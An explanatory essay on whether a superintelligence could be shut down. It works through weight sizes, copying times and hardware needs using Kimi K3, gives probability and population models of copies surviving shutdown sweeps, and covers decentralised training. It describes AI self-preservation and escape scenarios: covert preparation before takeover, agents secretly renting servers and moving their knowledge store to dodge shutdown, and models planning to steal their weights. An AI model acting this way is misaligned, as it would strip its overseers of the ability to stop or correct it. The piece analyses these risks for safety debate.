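# Why a superintelligence might not be contained by a single machine or building: distributed computing and the spread of AI capability

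## What an AI model is made of and what a shutdown has to reach

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but many researchers who expect one worry that people could lose control of it. A common reply is that people could simply switch it off. US President Donald Trump said something similar in 2026, that we "always have something to stop them." Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes him and points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs at once on many computers that don't share a single plug.

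People who doubt that a superintelligence could be shut down usually make two claims. The first is that a single AI system could spread across so many machines and owners that nobody could stop all of it. The second is that even if someone stopped it completely, other developers would still have systems that were as capable or soon would be. Either claim could be true without the other. Both depend on what a model is and where it is stored and run, and we can already see most of the relevant facts in models sold today.

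### Weights, training and compute

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in a long series of steps, and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who has the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run the model.

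Training sets the numbers that make up a model's weights. A developer's computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and practice tasks, measure how far each output falls short, and adjust the weights so that later outputs are slightly better. Running the finished model doesn't change the weights, but further training does. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026, trained it further, and in October began selling the result as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The newer model has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and the cloud firm Spheron (2026) gives the same file size for both, but the extra training changed the values in the file. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

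So halting a training run prevents a future model, and does nothing to models that already exist as files.

Training and running a model both require compute, the processing power of specialised chips, most of which sit in data centres. Training a leading model occupies many chips for weeks or months, sometimes at several sites. Running one copy takes far fewer, but the need grows with the number of users. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions in July because it lacked the compute to serve them. The model was already finished and its file could easily be copied, but Moonshot didn't have enough chips to run more copies. Chips also limit countries competing in AI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) says the chips a country owns limit how many instances of a model it can run, and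 how fast.

### Copies and agents

A copy is one running instance of a model, meaning one group of chips with the weights loaded into memory. Thousands of copies can run at once from the same weights. According to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI data centres, each copy of Kimi K3 needs at least eight Nvidia chips, a rack of 72 chips holds up to nine copies, and a service for real customers runs on several racks. Software called a gateway receives each request and passes it to one of the copies, and the customer doesn't need to know which.

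Developers of the leading commercial models run them in several data centres. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive in 2023, considers what would happen if an engineer discovered that GPT-4, then the company's best model, had "gone rogue" and was preparing to copy itself across the internet. OpenAI would have to turn off ChatGPT and several separate services for programmers, perhaps dozens of systems in data centres around the world. Microsoft would have to act too, because it ran GPT-4 services of its own. Both firms probably had further copies in internal experiments, and they may not have kept a list of them. This is an outsider's reconstruction, and "dozens" is a guess, but cloud companies do deliberately spread a service over several buildings. They do this so that customers notice little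 when one building fails, which also means that the model would keep running if only one were turned off.

An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Software around the model carries out each action the model chooses and feeds the result back in as new text, and the model then chooses the next step. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small computer chip and verified it in simulation, and another job in which more than 20 subagents analysed gravitational-wave data in parallel.

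The weights do not change while an agent works, so its progress is stored elsewhere, mostly in the accumulated text and any files it has produced. In the model card *Kimi K3* (the technical summary published with the model), Moonshot AI tells users to send the model's earlier messages back to it in full, including its reasoning, as a conversation or task continues. If a machine fails during a job and that record survives elsewhere, another copy of the model can continue the job.

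### Open-weight and closed models

How hard it is to find every copy depends mostly on who has the file. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or a close partner, such as Microsoft for GPT-4, and everyone else uses the model through a service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, as The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) explains. Moonshot put K3's weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 27 July 2026, and K3.1 Pro's followed in early November.

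Open-weight models can come with licence conditions. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3, and CoreWeave tells customers to bring a valid licence with the weights. But Moonshot can enforce its licence only through the courts, because it has no technical means of removing copies from other people's computers.

### A worked example: Kimi K3

The Moonshot AI model card gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and the storage format of its weights as MXFP4, which spends four bits on each number. Eight bits make a byte, so the weights should fill

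2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The real files are somewhat larger, partly because the format also stores a shared scaling factor for each small block of numbers. Hyperstack, a cloud company, installed the model on 28 July, the day after the weights came out, and measured 1.56 terabytes in 96 files (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). A two-terabyte drive for a home computer would hold all of them.

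The time needed to copy the weights is their size in bits divided by the connection speed. Ten gigabits a second is modest for a data centre, and one gigabit a second is fast for a home connection.

| Size of the weights | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 terabytes (four bits per parameter) | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 1.56 terabytes (as measured) | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |

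These times hold only if the connection runs at full speed throughout. Hyperstack's download took about 32 minutes, with four machines each fetching a complete set in parallel.

Running the model takes much more equipment than storing it. K3 consists largely of 896 blocks called experts, but it uses only 16 of them, and about 104 billion parameters in total, for each token. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay in the chips' memory. Nvidia's DGX B300, a current machine, has eight chips with 288 gigabytes each, or 2.3 terabytes in total, by Nvidia's specifications. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, says that K3 "can barely fit" in one of these machines, because the chips also need room for the text they are working on. With the slightly older B200, the minimum is 16 chips.

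Hyperstack used 32 of the still older H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would fill 19 of those chips, but the software must split the model into equal slices, and the model's dimensions allow 16 or 32 slices but no number in between. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users efficiently, but one copy can run on far fewer.

A single copy of K3 can therefore run in a machine 44 centimetres high, 48 wide and 90 deep that draws 14.5 kilowatts. A company with an ordinary server room and good cooling could house one, or it could rent the hardware. Hyperstack lists its 32 chips at $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Its copy was answering requests eleven minutes after the engineers started the software. Including the download of the weights, the process took about three quarters of an hour.

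The supply of suitable hardware is also growing. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia ships more than 1,000 racks a month of its newest system, Vera Rubin, with 72 chips in each. If each rack held nine copies of K3, as CoreWeave's racks do, one month's shipments could run about 9,000 copies. The buyers are cloud companies that want the chips for paying customers, so the amount of hardware shipped is weak evidence of how much anyone could use without being noticed.

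A superintelligence might be much bigger than K3. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. At four bits each, those would fill 5 terabytes, take a little over an hour to copy at 10 gigabits a second, and need at least three of the eight-chip machines to run. Each copy of a model that size would cost more and fewer places could run it, but the model still wouldn't be tied to a single building.

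### Four things a shutdown may have to reach

"Shutting down" a model can mean stopping any of the following, and they call for quite different measures.

1. **The running copies.** With a closed model these are on machines that one company or a few companies control, and those companies can find them if their records are good. With K3 they are on the machines of whoever downloaded it, and nobody has a full list.

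2. **The stored weights.** A copy that stops running loses its work in progress, but the file it came from is still on a disk, and disks keep their contents without power. To prevent a restart, somebody has to delete or lock away every stored set, backups included. One surviving set is enough to start again.

3. **The people and firms able to restart it.** They need the weights, the chips and a reason, and the reason can be trivial. Microsoft turned off its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after release, when users had taught it to post offensive messages. About a week later, as Second Thoughts recounts, Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during testing. In the case of K3 the group of possible restarters is very wide. The installation guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, covers chips from Nvidia and AMD and links to a version for those of the Chinese company Huawei, so no single chipmaker could cut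 off the supply.

4. **Other models of equal ability.** On the day K3.1 Pro went on sale, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its index, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Had OpenAI deleted every file of GPT-6 Astra that day, four models from three other companies would still have scored as high or higher. The choice of index matters here. scaling01 regards this one as a measure of everyday usefulness, and on a broader index put the original K3 four to five months behind the American leaders.

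A power cut at one site stops only the copies running there. Copies in other buildings keep running, and they take over the site's requests if those buildings have spare chips. The weights stored on the site's disks are inaccessible only until the power returns. The cut does not affect rival models or the people who could restart this one.

The idea of pulling the plug fits reasonably well in one situation, when a new, unreleased model runs at a single site and its weights are stored nowhere else. Even then, cutting the power only pauses the model, and someone still has to decide what to do with the stored weights.

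## The argument that no single switch would be enough

The argument against relying on a shutdown has five premises. Writers on the subject often run them together, but they support different conclusions.

1. A model doesn't depend on any particular machine.
2. Suitable hardware belongs to many owners in many countries, and no single authority can give orders to all of them.
3. Someone or something has a reason to keep the system running. That could be the people who profit from it or rely on it, or the system itself, if it can't finish its task once it is off.
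4. The system can spread faster than people can detect it and agree on what to do.
5. Other developers soon have systems that are just as capable.

Premises 1 to 4 support the conclusion that *this system survives*, meaning that some copy of one particular AI keeps running or can start again. The argument uses all four. If one company owned all the suitable hardware, it could turn the system off. If neither people nor the system had a reason to keep it running, the owners would switch off their machines. If people noticed early enough, they could act while all the copies were still in one place.

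Premise 5 supports the conclusion that *the capability survives* in other developers' models. This conclusion is much easier to establish because it doesn't require any AI to escape, resist or even misbehave. It requires only that several companies train similar models and have commercial reasons to continue, as they do now. It is also less alarming by itself, because a rival model of equal ability may be well behaved.

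### Reasons to keep a system running

Even operators who control every machine may hesitate to shut them down, because acting early is expensive and unpopular, and if it works, nobody sees the disaster it prevented. Steve Newman's essay in Second Thoughts gives some precedents. In January 1986, NASA's leaders launched the space shuttle Challenger despite explicit warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. In 2005, the mayor of New Orleans resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and over 70,000 people didn't get out.

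Newman expects the pressure to be worse with an AI. Shareholders, employees and customers would each lose something definite, while the benefit, a smaller chance of some unknown disaster, would be spread over everyone on Earth. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, senior employees were about to receive millions of dollars each from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion. The board soon had to take him back.

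One reader commented on the essay that people turned against the board because it had no real reason for what it did, and that switching off an AI would work if there was a real reason to do it. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but early evidence against an AI would probably be ambiguous, particularly if the AI was hiding what it did. The operators would then struggle to justify themselves, as the board did.

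Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think companies are already ignoring warnings. They say that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, staff explained each case away by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. Those explanations may well have been correct, but staff could also call a test contrived when the model in it was competent.

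Officials at the British foreign ministry once asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In response, *Can't we just unplug it?* (Sourbut, 2023) describes six properties that make something hard to turn off, most of them familiar from outside computing.

| Property | Why it makes a system hard to turn off | Some of Sourbut's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It becomes powerful before anyone can react | Flash floods, pandemics |
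| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices its power or its harmful aims in time | Coups, hidden reservoirs of disease |
| Robustness | No single failure stops it | The internet, ant colonies |
| Dependence | People would suffer without it | Large banks, telecoms |
| Defence | It can fight back, or threaten to | Armies, large companies |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Invasive species, computer viruses |

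A system with enough of any one of the six properties can be very hard to unplug. All six describe a single system and none concerns rival developers, so the list supports only the conclusion that this system would survive an attempt to unplug it.

Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble first, as much through emotional attachment to AI companions as through economic reliance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* when he asked, "where is the off switch to the Internet?" The internet stays on because so many people need it, even though it has no goals of its own.

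An AI could also have a reason to avoid shutdown without anything like a fear of death. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to solve a hard mathematical problem. People who might turn it off could prevent it from finding the solution, so stopping them would help it reach its goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any long task. Sourbut notes that it wouldn't apply to a "corrigible" AI, one that accepts correction and shutdown, but that researchers don't yet know how to build one reliably.

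### Speed and concealment

*Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), divides the book's scenario of how an AI might take over into four stages. In the first, researchers build an AI that gets better at improving itself. In the second, the AI takes over most of that work and quickly becomes far more capable. In the third, "covert preparation", it makes a long-term plan, acts friendly, and escapes from human control if it needs to. It acts openly only in the fourth. People would probably try to switch it off at that point, when copies were already running elsewhere.

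Yudkowsky and Soares describe much the same scenario and suggest where the copies might be. The AI could have "begged refuge in the datacenter of some rogue state", or it could be running smaller, more efficient versions of itself on stolen computers.

Both accounts assume that the AI would plan much better than its opponents. In the talk, Bostrom argues that humans have an off switch too, since anyone can strangle us, and that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to use it. They never did, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be much better at that than we are.

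The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that intelligence brings power so directly. In a review quoted in the reading-group notes, he points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable power. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control what mice do, and a superintelligence might have a similar relationship to us. Davis's objection weakens the chimpanzee comparison, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would plan badly, and an AI might not need to plan brilliantly if people were slow enough.

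Newman ends with a short story about such a case. A company's AI agents have been secretly renting servers to run more copies of themselves. The engineers find out and recommend a shutdown, but thousands of businesses rely on the product, so the board asks for 24 hours to investigate. The agents notice that some of their servers are gone and start moving their shared store of knowledge elsewhere. An engineer closes the main store but forgets a second one used for testing, and by the time anyone corrects this, the agents have moved everything they need. People detect the problem in time but lose because they can't agree quickly enough. The story is fiction, so it is evidence only that the steps fit together.

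### A simple model of survival

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares a superintelligence to a computer virus or the Bitcoin network. Both run on machines with many different owners, and nobody can simply turn either off, although people have had some success against particular viruses. Engineers also spread ordinary services over many machines, and Sourbut notes that they even plan for someone pulling the power supply. Anyone who wants to stop such a service has to find every place it runs and act against each one.

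Suppose copies of an AI run at *n* sites, and an attempt to shut down any one site succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping every site is *pⁿ*. When *p* is less than 1, that chance falls exponentially as the number of sites grows.

| Number of sites | 95% success at each site | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
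| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

A method that works 95% of the time at one site stops all 20 sites only 36% of the time, and almost never stops all 100. To have a 95% chance of stopping 100 sites, people would need a method that works 99.95% of the time at each.

Real sites aren't independent, and this usually makes a complete shutdown easier. If five cloud companies own the 100 sites and each can switch off all its own machines with one order, the chance of stopping everything is 77%, the same as for five sites. Copies might also share a power grid, a software supplier or a billing company, any of which could stop many copies at once. An AI that understood this would try to spread across owners with as little in common as possible.

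A shutdown can also fail more badly when the sites share a common point of failure. If each of 100 independent sites has a 95% chance of being shut down, about five survive on average, and more than 20 almost never do. If all 100 depend on a single order with a 95% chance of working, there is a 5% chance that every site survives.

Some sites will also be harder to shut down than others, and the chance of stopping every site can't be higher than the chance of stopping the hardest one. If one copy runs under a government that has only a 50% chance of cooperating, the chance of stopping them all is at most 50%. This is why the rogue state in Yudkowsky and Soares's account matters so much, even though it might host only a few copies.

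### Adding regrowth

The table covers a single attempt, but people could try again. If each attempt has an independent 95% chance of stopping each surviving site, the chance that all 100 sites have been stopped is 78% after two attempts and 99% after three. Having many sites therefore protects an AI for long only if new copies appear between attempts.

A sweep that catches 95% of sites leaves one in 20, so the total rises only if each survivor starts more than 19 others before the next sweep. If a sweep catches only half the sites, each survivor needs to start more than one on average. People can improve their chances by catching more sites each time, or by sweeping more often so that survivors have less time to spread.

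Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, treat the problem as ecologists treat an animal population. They count "units", meaning active AI systems that can help to add more such systems. A file of weights on a disk doesn't count, and neither does an empty server. Over one interval, a population of *N* units that work separately changes by

*N* × (κ*q* − μ).

Here *q* is the chance that one unit's attempt to add others succeeds, κ (kappa) is the average number of units it adds when it does, and μ (mu) is the share of existing units that people remove or that run out of resources. The population grows when *q* is greater than μ ÷ κ. For example, if a success adds one unit and a fifth of the units disappear in each interval, attempts have to succeed more than 20% of the time for the population to grow. This threshold doesn't depend on the population's size, because a population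 ten times as large gains and loses ten times as many units.

Size does matter if the units work together on one shared attempt, because a larger group can search more ways of breaking into computers and pool what it finds. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the group's chance of failure falls by a fixed proportion each time the group doubles. In their worked example, 16 units succeed 10% of the time, and each doubling reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The group's chance of success is then

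1 − 0.9 × (*N* ÷ 16)^(−0.035).

In this example, a group grows only if its success rate is above 20%, which takes about 463 units. Smaller groups shrink and larger ones grow, even though their individual units are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the biologist Warder Allee, who studied how goldfish survive better in groups.

Crawley and Tanaka mainly worry that a company could watch 16 agents fail to spread in a test and wrongly conclude that 1,000 would fail too. But the same formula is encouraging for anyone trying to stop a population that has already spread. If they removed enough copies to push the number below 463 and keep it there, the rest would dwindle, so they wouldn't have to find every copy.

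The model leaves out some things that would help people contain the AI. In the model, hardware never runs short, communication between units never becomes a bottleneck, and a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. In practice, more copies mean more rented servers, more stolen accounts and more victims who might complain. The model also leaves out something that would help the AI, because it can't represent somebody restarting the AI from a stored file after the last active copy has gone. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory, and it can't show whether any existing AI is near such a threshold.

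Shutting down servers raises the share of an AI's copies lost in each interval, and if people do it fast enough, the number of copies will fall even if the AI copies itself reliably. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, therefore goes too far in saying that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can reliably copy itself.

### Objections about chips, power and coordination

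A virus can run on almost any computer, but a model as large as Kimi K3 needs at least eight data-centre chips. Most computers a virus could infect therefore couldn't run the model, and the companies that rent out suitable machines at least know which customers are paying.

The usual reply is that an AI needs far fewer copies than a virus. A few of the thousands of machines that Nvidia ships every month would be enough to keep an AI running, and its weights can be stored on an ordinary disk without special chips. A chip shortage could hardly prevent an AI from surviving as a few running copies or stored weights, though it could prevent the rapid spread that premise 4 requires.

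Getting new computers is a longer-term problem for an AI. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, the investor Balaji Srinivasan argues that AIs will have to live in symbiosis with people because computers can't build more computers without human help. He argues that even the Bitcoin network can't run without people. The podcast's host disagrees and sees a significant chance that AIs become largely independent of humans within five to ten years.

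Srinivasan is right that people currently run the power stations and chip factories. But they run them for their own purposes, and a hidden copy on a rented server uses the same electricity as the customer next to it. Cutting off its supply could mean cutting off everyone else's, which raises Bostrom's question about the internet again. Controlling these supplies gives people more power over an AI that needs to keep growing for years than over one that needs to last a month.

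Srinivasan also mentions adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model malfunction. People can look for them more easily when they have the model's weights. Copies with identical weights would probably share weaknesses, so one input might disable many of them, however widely they had spread. An AI could reduce this risk by filtering what its copies read or by training them to differ.

Scattered copies of a superintelligence may not act as one system. Even with identical weights, copies with different tasks and information could end up pursuing different aims. They could stay coordinated by sharing files and messages, but that traffic might help people find them. Copies that avoided contact would lose the benefits of collaboration in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

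Sourbut's list of robust systems includes decentralised insurgencies. Groups without a common command can be very hard to eliminate, because capturing one reveals little about the others. This suggests that poor coordination among copies of an AI makes a planned takeover less likely without making a complete shutdown much easier. It also makes it less clear what it means for the system to survive, since the surviving copies might eventually have little in common except their weights.

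The biggest unknown is how large a superintelligence would be. If it were a hundred times as large as K3, one copy would need roughly a hundred of the eight-chip machines, or 800 chips, drawing about 1.5 megawatts. The 1,000 racks that Nvidia ships in a month could run about 90 copies, compared with 9,000 of K3. Far fewer owners could have a copy running on their hardware without noticing.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI could work out how to run smaller, more efficient copies of itself. This is plausible, since human researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. But nobody knows how far a superintelligence could shrink before it stopped being one. A reduced version might survive on stolen computers but no longer be able to outplan the people looking for it. It would then have to stay hidden until it could get enough chips to run the full model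 again.

### Whether rivals would keep up

The claim that the capability survives may be wrong, because a sufficiently powerful AI might stop anyone from building another. *The polarity problem* calls the outcome unipolar if one AI ends up in control and multipolar if several hold power. The first AI to seek power could block its rivals if it gains power quickly compared with the time before the next one appears. Premise 5 would then be false, but people would be no safer, because they couldn't stop the AI in control.

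Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world completely a decisive strategic advantage. Many people doubt that any project could get one. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes their view that progress will be gradual, that trade and theft will spread it among many projects, and that coalitions will hold back whoever is in front. But he argues that a project could gain a decisive lead even if progress is gradual.

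Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the online discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but he saw little reason to expect such an advantage otherwise. He thought a company that came to dominate the economy more slowly was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with taking everyone else's.

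Faster progress therefore makes an AI more likely to survive attempts to stop it, but makes its rivals less likely to keep up. If one AI leaps far ahead within weeks, people have little time to detect it and agree to act. If progress is gradual, rivals keep up, but people have more time to notice a dangerous system and better tools to use against it. Both conclusions hold fully only if an AI survives every attempt to stop it and rivals match it soon afterwards. That could happen, for example, if the AI spreads quickly but can't stop others from training their own. However, this scenario is narrower than either conclusion requires separately.

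Rival AIs of equal ability could also help shut down a superintelligence. In a 2007 talk, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a large population of AIs and humans living under a common constitution. Humans would probably think too slowly to monitor the AIs, he said, but AIs could monitor each other, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the rules. This works only if most of the AIs want to stop the offender. If similar training gave them all the same faults, they might help it instead.

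## Training and running one model across many sites

An AI can spread across many owners' machines only if it can run on the machines it finds. Kimi K3 could do this because a complete copy fits on one server. Training has been harder to distribute across sites. Until recently, developers trained each large model in one building or a few neighbouring ones, so anyone who wanted to prevent a future model knew where to intervene. Newer methods let developers train one model on several continents at once, and unrelated owners have pooled their machines to train a model with 72 billion parameters.

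### Why training needed one building

The simplest way to share training among many chips is called data parallelism. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and works through its own portion of the training text. At each step, every group calculates a slightly different adjustment to the weights. The groups then exchange these adjustments and all apply the average, which keeps their copies identical. No group can start the next step until this is done, so one slow or broken machine holds up all the others.

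Chips in a training run update each other several times a second, and each exchange carries about as much data as the whole model, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. This takes very fast links. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives speeds of over 4,000 gigabits a second within one server and over 200 within one cluster of servers. Between distant data centres, the speed can fall to a few hundred megabits a second, hundreds of times slower than within a cluster.

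The research group Epoch AI (2025) calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. These connections typically upload about 60 megabits a second, so each of the model's roughly 235,000 training updates would take eight days.

A company with enough money can lay faster cables and keep exchanging data at every step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sets out a plan for a training run that draws 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the US can supply. The plan uses 23 sites near existing gas plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. At each step, the sites would calculate for about five seconds, then exchange data for about a quarter of a second. The network would cost roughly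 $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Some companies already do this on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. Long cables add points of failure, and a network across several states needs many permits.

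### Training with fewer exchanges

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a cheaper solution in 2023, called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. The sites exchange data much less often:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own portion of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, up to about 500. The copies gradually drift apart.
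3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites exchange these accumulated changes and average them.
5. Each site applies the average to the weights it started with. All the copies are now identical again, and the next round begins.

Suppose one of the weights is 1.00 at the start of a round. After 500 steps, it is 1.06 at one site and 1.02 at another. The average of the two changes, 0.06 and 0.02, is 0.04, so both sites start the next round with 1.04. DiLoCo also carries over some of the change from earlier rounds, and Douillard's team got much better models this way than with plain averaging.

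Sites that exchange data every 500 training steps, instead of after every step, send one 500th as much. Epoch AI describes the resulting loss of quality as small, but it grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as dividing the available computing by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one data centre to produce an equally good model.

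Developers can also shrink each message by rounding the numbers to eight bits or fewer, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round.

In the original DiLoCo, every site still has to take part in each exchange. Google researchers removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program, the synchroniser, combines the changes from whichever groups of chips have sent them, and can continue even if only one group has. A group that drops out catches up when it returns.

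In a simulation of a cluster of 1.2 million chips, chips failed more than once a minute. When split into eight independent groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for standard training that could also drop failed chips. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with independent groups scored about as well as conventionally trained ones.

Google designed this method to handle broken hardware, but the software would treat a deliberate shutdown of one site the same way. The other sites would carry on, whereas with the older method, cutting the power to one site would halt the whole run at least briefly. But the synchroniser is still a weak point, and one company controls both it and all the sites.

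### The INTELLECT-1 run

In autumn 2024, the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines from 30 companies and individuals. The run lasted 42 days and used up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, in five countries (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*).

Each machine trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then sent its accumulated change at one byte per parameter. Averaged over those 38 minutes, the speed needed is

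10 billion × 8 bits ÷ (38 × 60 seconds) = 35 megabits a second.

A good home connection is fast enough for that. Exchanging the usual four bytes per parameter after every step would have required 14 gigabits a second, and the machines' links offered between 0.5 and 4. Exchanging data 100 times less often, and sending one byte per parameter instead of four, cut the traffic 400-fold.

However, each participant needed more than 35 megabits a second. The machines passed their changes around a ring, and in a ring of 14, each machine sends almost twice the size of the model, which raises the average to about 65 megabits a second. The data also travelled in bursts, because the machines stopped training while they exchanged it. Across three continents, the median exchange took 469 seconds, which works out at about 320 megabits a second for a full ring. Over a 60-megabit home connection, each exchange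 would have taken 41 minutes, longer than the training between exchanges.

The run held up fairly well when machines dropped out. The software removed any machine that had sent no signal for six seconds, and a new one could copy the current weights from another participant within an hour. When four of the 12 machines then taking part disappeared at once, the team lost some work but continued from a saved version.

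Although the run was spread across many machines, it had two weak points. All the machines communicated through a private network from one company, Tailscale, and sent regular signals to a master record of who was taking part. Shutting down either the network or the record would probably have stopped the training until somebody set up a replacement.

INTELLECT-1 wasn't a strong model even for its time. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Meta's LLaMA-13B, from 2023, was trained on the same amount of text and scored 46.9%.

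### Distributed and decentralised training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work across several distant sites. Decentralised training uses computers contributed by a community, with no central coordinator. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 in several data centres was distributed. The paper classes INTELLECT-1 as decentralised because many parties supplied the machines, even though Prime Intellect organised the run.

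No training system is fully decentralised yet. Some send all updates through one server, and others rely on an organisation to assign the work and keep track of the machines. A fully decentralised system would need neither. Participants would join without anyone's permission, check each other's work with cryptographic proofs, and replace any machine that failed.

A company that trains a model at ten sites can stop them all with one order, so distributed training makes a shutdown only slightly harder if the company cooperates. Kryś and colleagues worry more about a true peer-to-peer network, which would have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They argue that it could undermine shutdown more than releasing open weights does. People who download a model still need specialised chips to run it at scale, and most of those chips are in large clusters that governments can find.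 A peer-to-peer network could train and run a model across computers outside those clusters.

This argument applies only to running a model at scale. Serving millions of users takes a large cluster, but a single server can keep one copy of K3 running. Clusters therefore give governments some control over how widely people use an open-weight model, but much less over whether a copy survives.

The same methods could also hide a training run controlled by one organisation. A developer could rent machines from several cloud companies, none of which would see enough of the computing to recognise a large run. An exchange every 38 minutes leaves few traces in network traffic, and the developer could make the interval longer.

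### The largest decentralised runs

Prime Intellect trained its next model differently, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts practice tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing, and separate machines can do it using a copy of the model that is a few training steps out of date. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way on a worldwide network that anyone could join. Epoch AI counted more than 800 participating machines.

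INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and may not have improved on it. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it did slightly worse than the original, though it's unclear whether the decentralised training caused this. Prime Intellect later used conventional, centralised training for its larger model, INTELLECT-3.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed decentralised training run by amount of computing used. At least 70 participants contributed to the 72-billion-parameter model. About 24 were active at any time, and the system used the work of 17 on average. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

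Participants trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, and each then sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its accumulated change. Each number took two bits, plus 12 to record its position, instead of the usual 32. This makes the message 146 times smaller:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 146.

Even so, each message was about two gigabytes, and every participant had to download everyone else's. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second per node. If a node means one participant, downloading 19 messages at that speed would take about ten minutes rather than 70 seconds. The limit may instead apply to each of a participant's eight chips, so that a participant would need about four gigabits a second. Few homes have a connection that fast or eight such chips.

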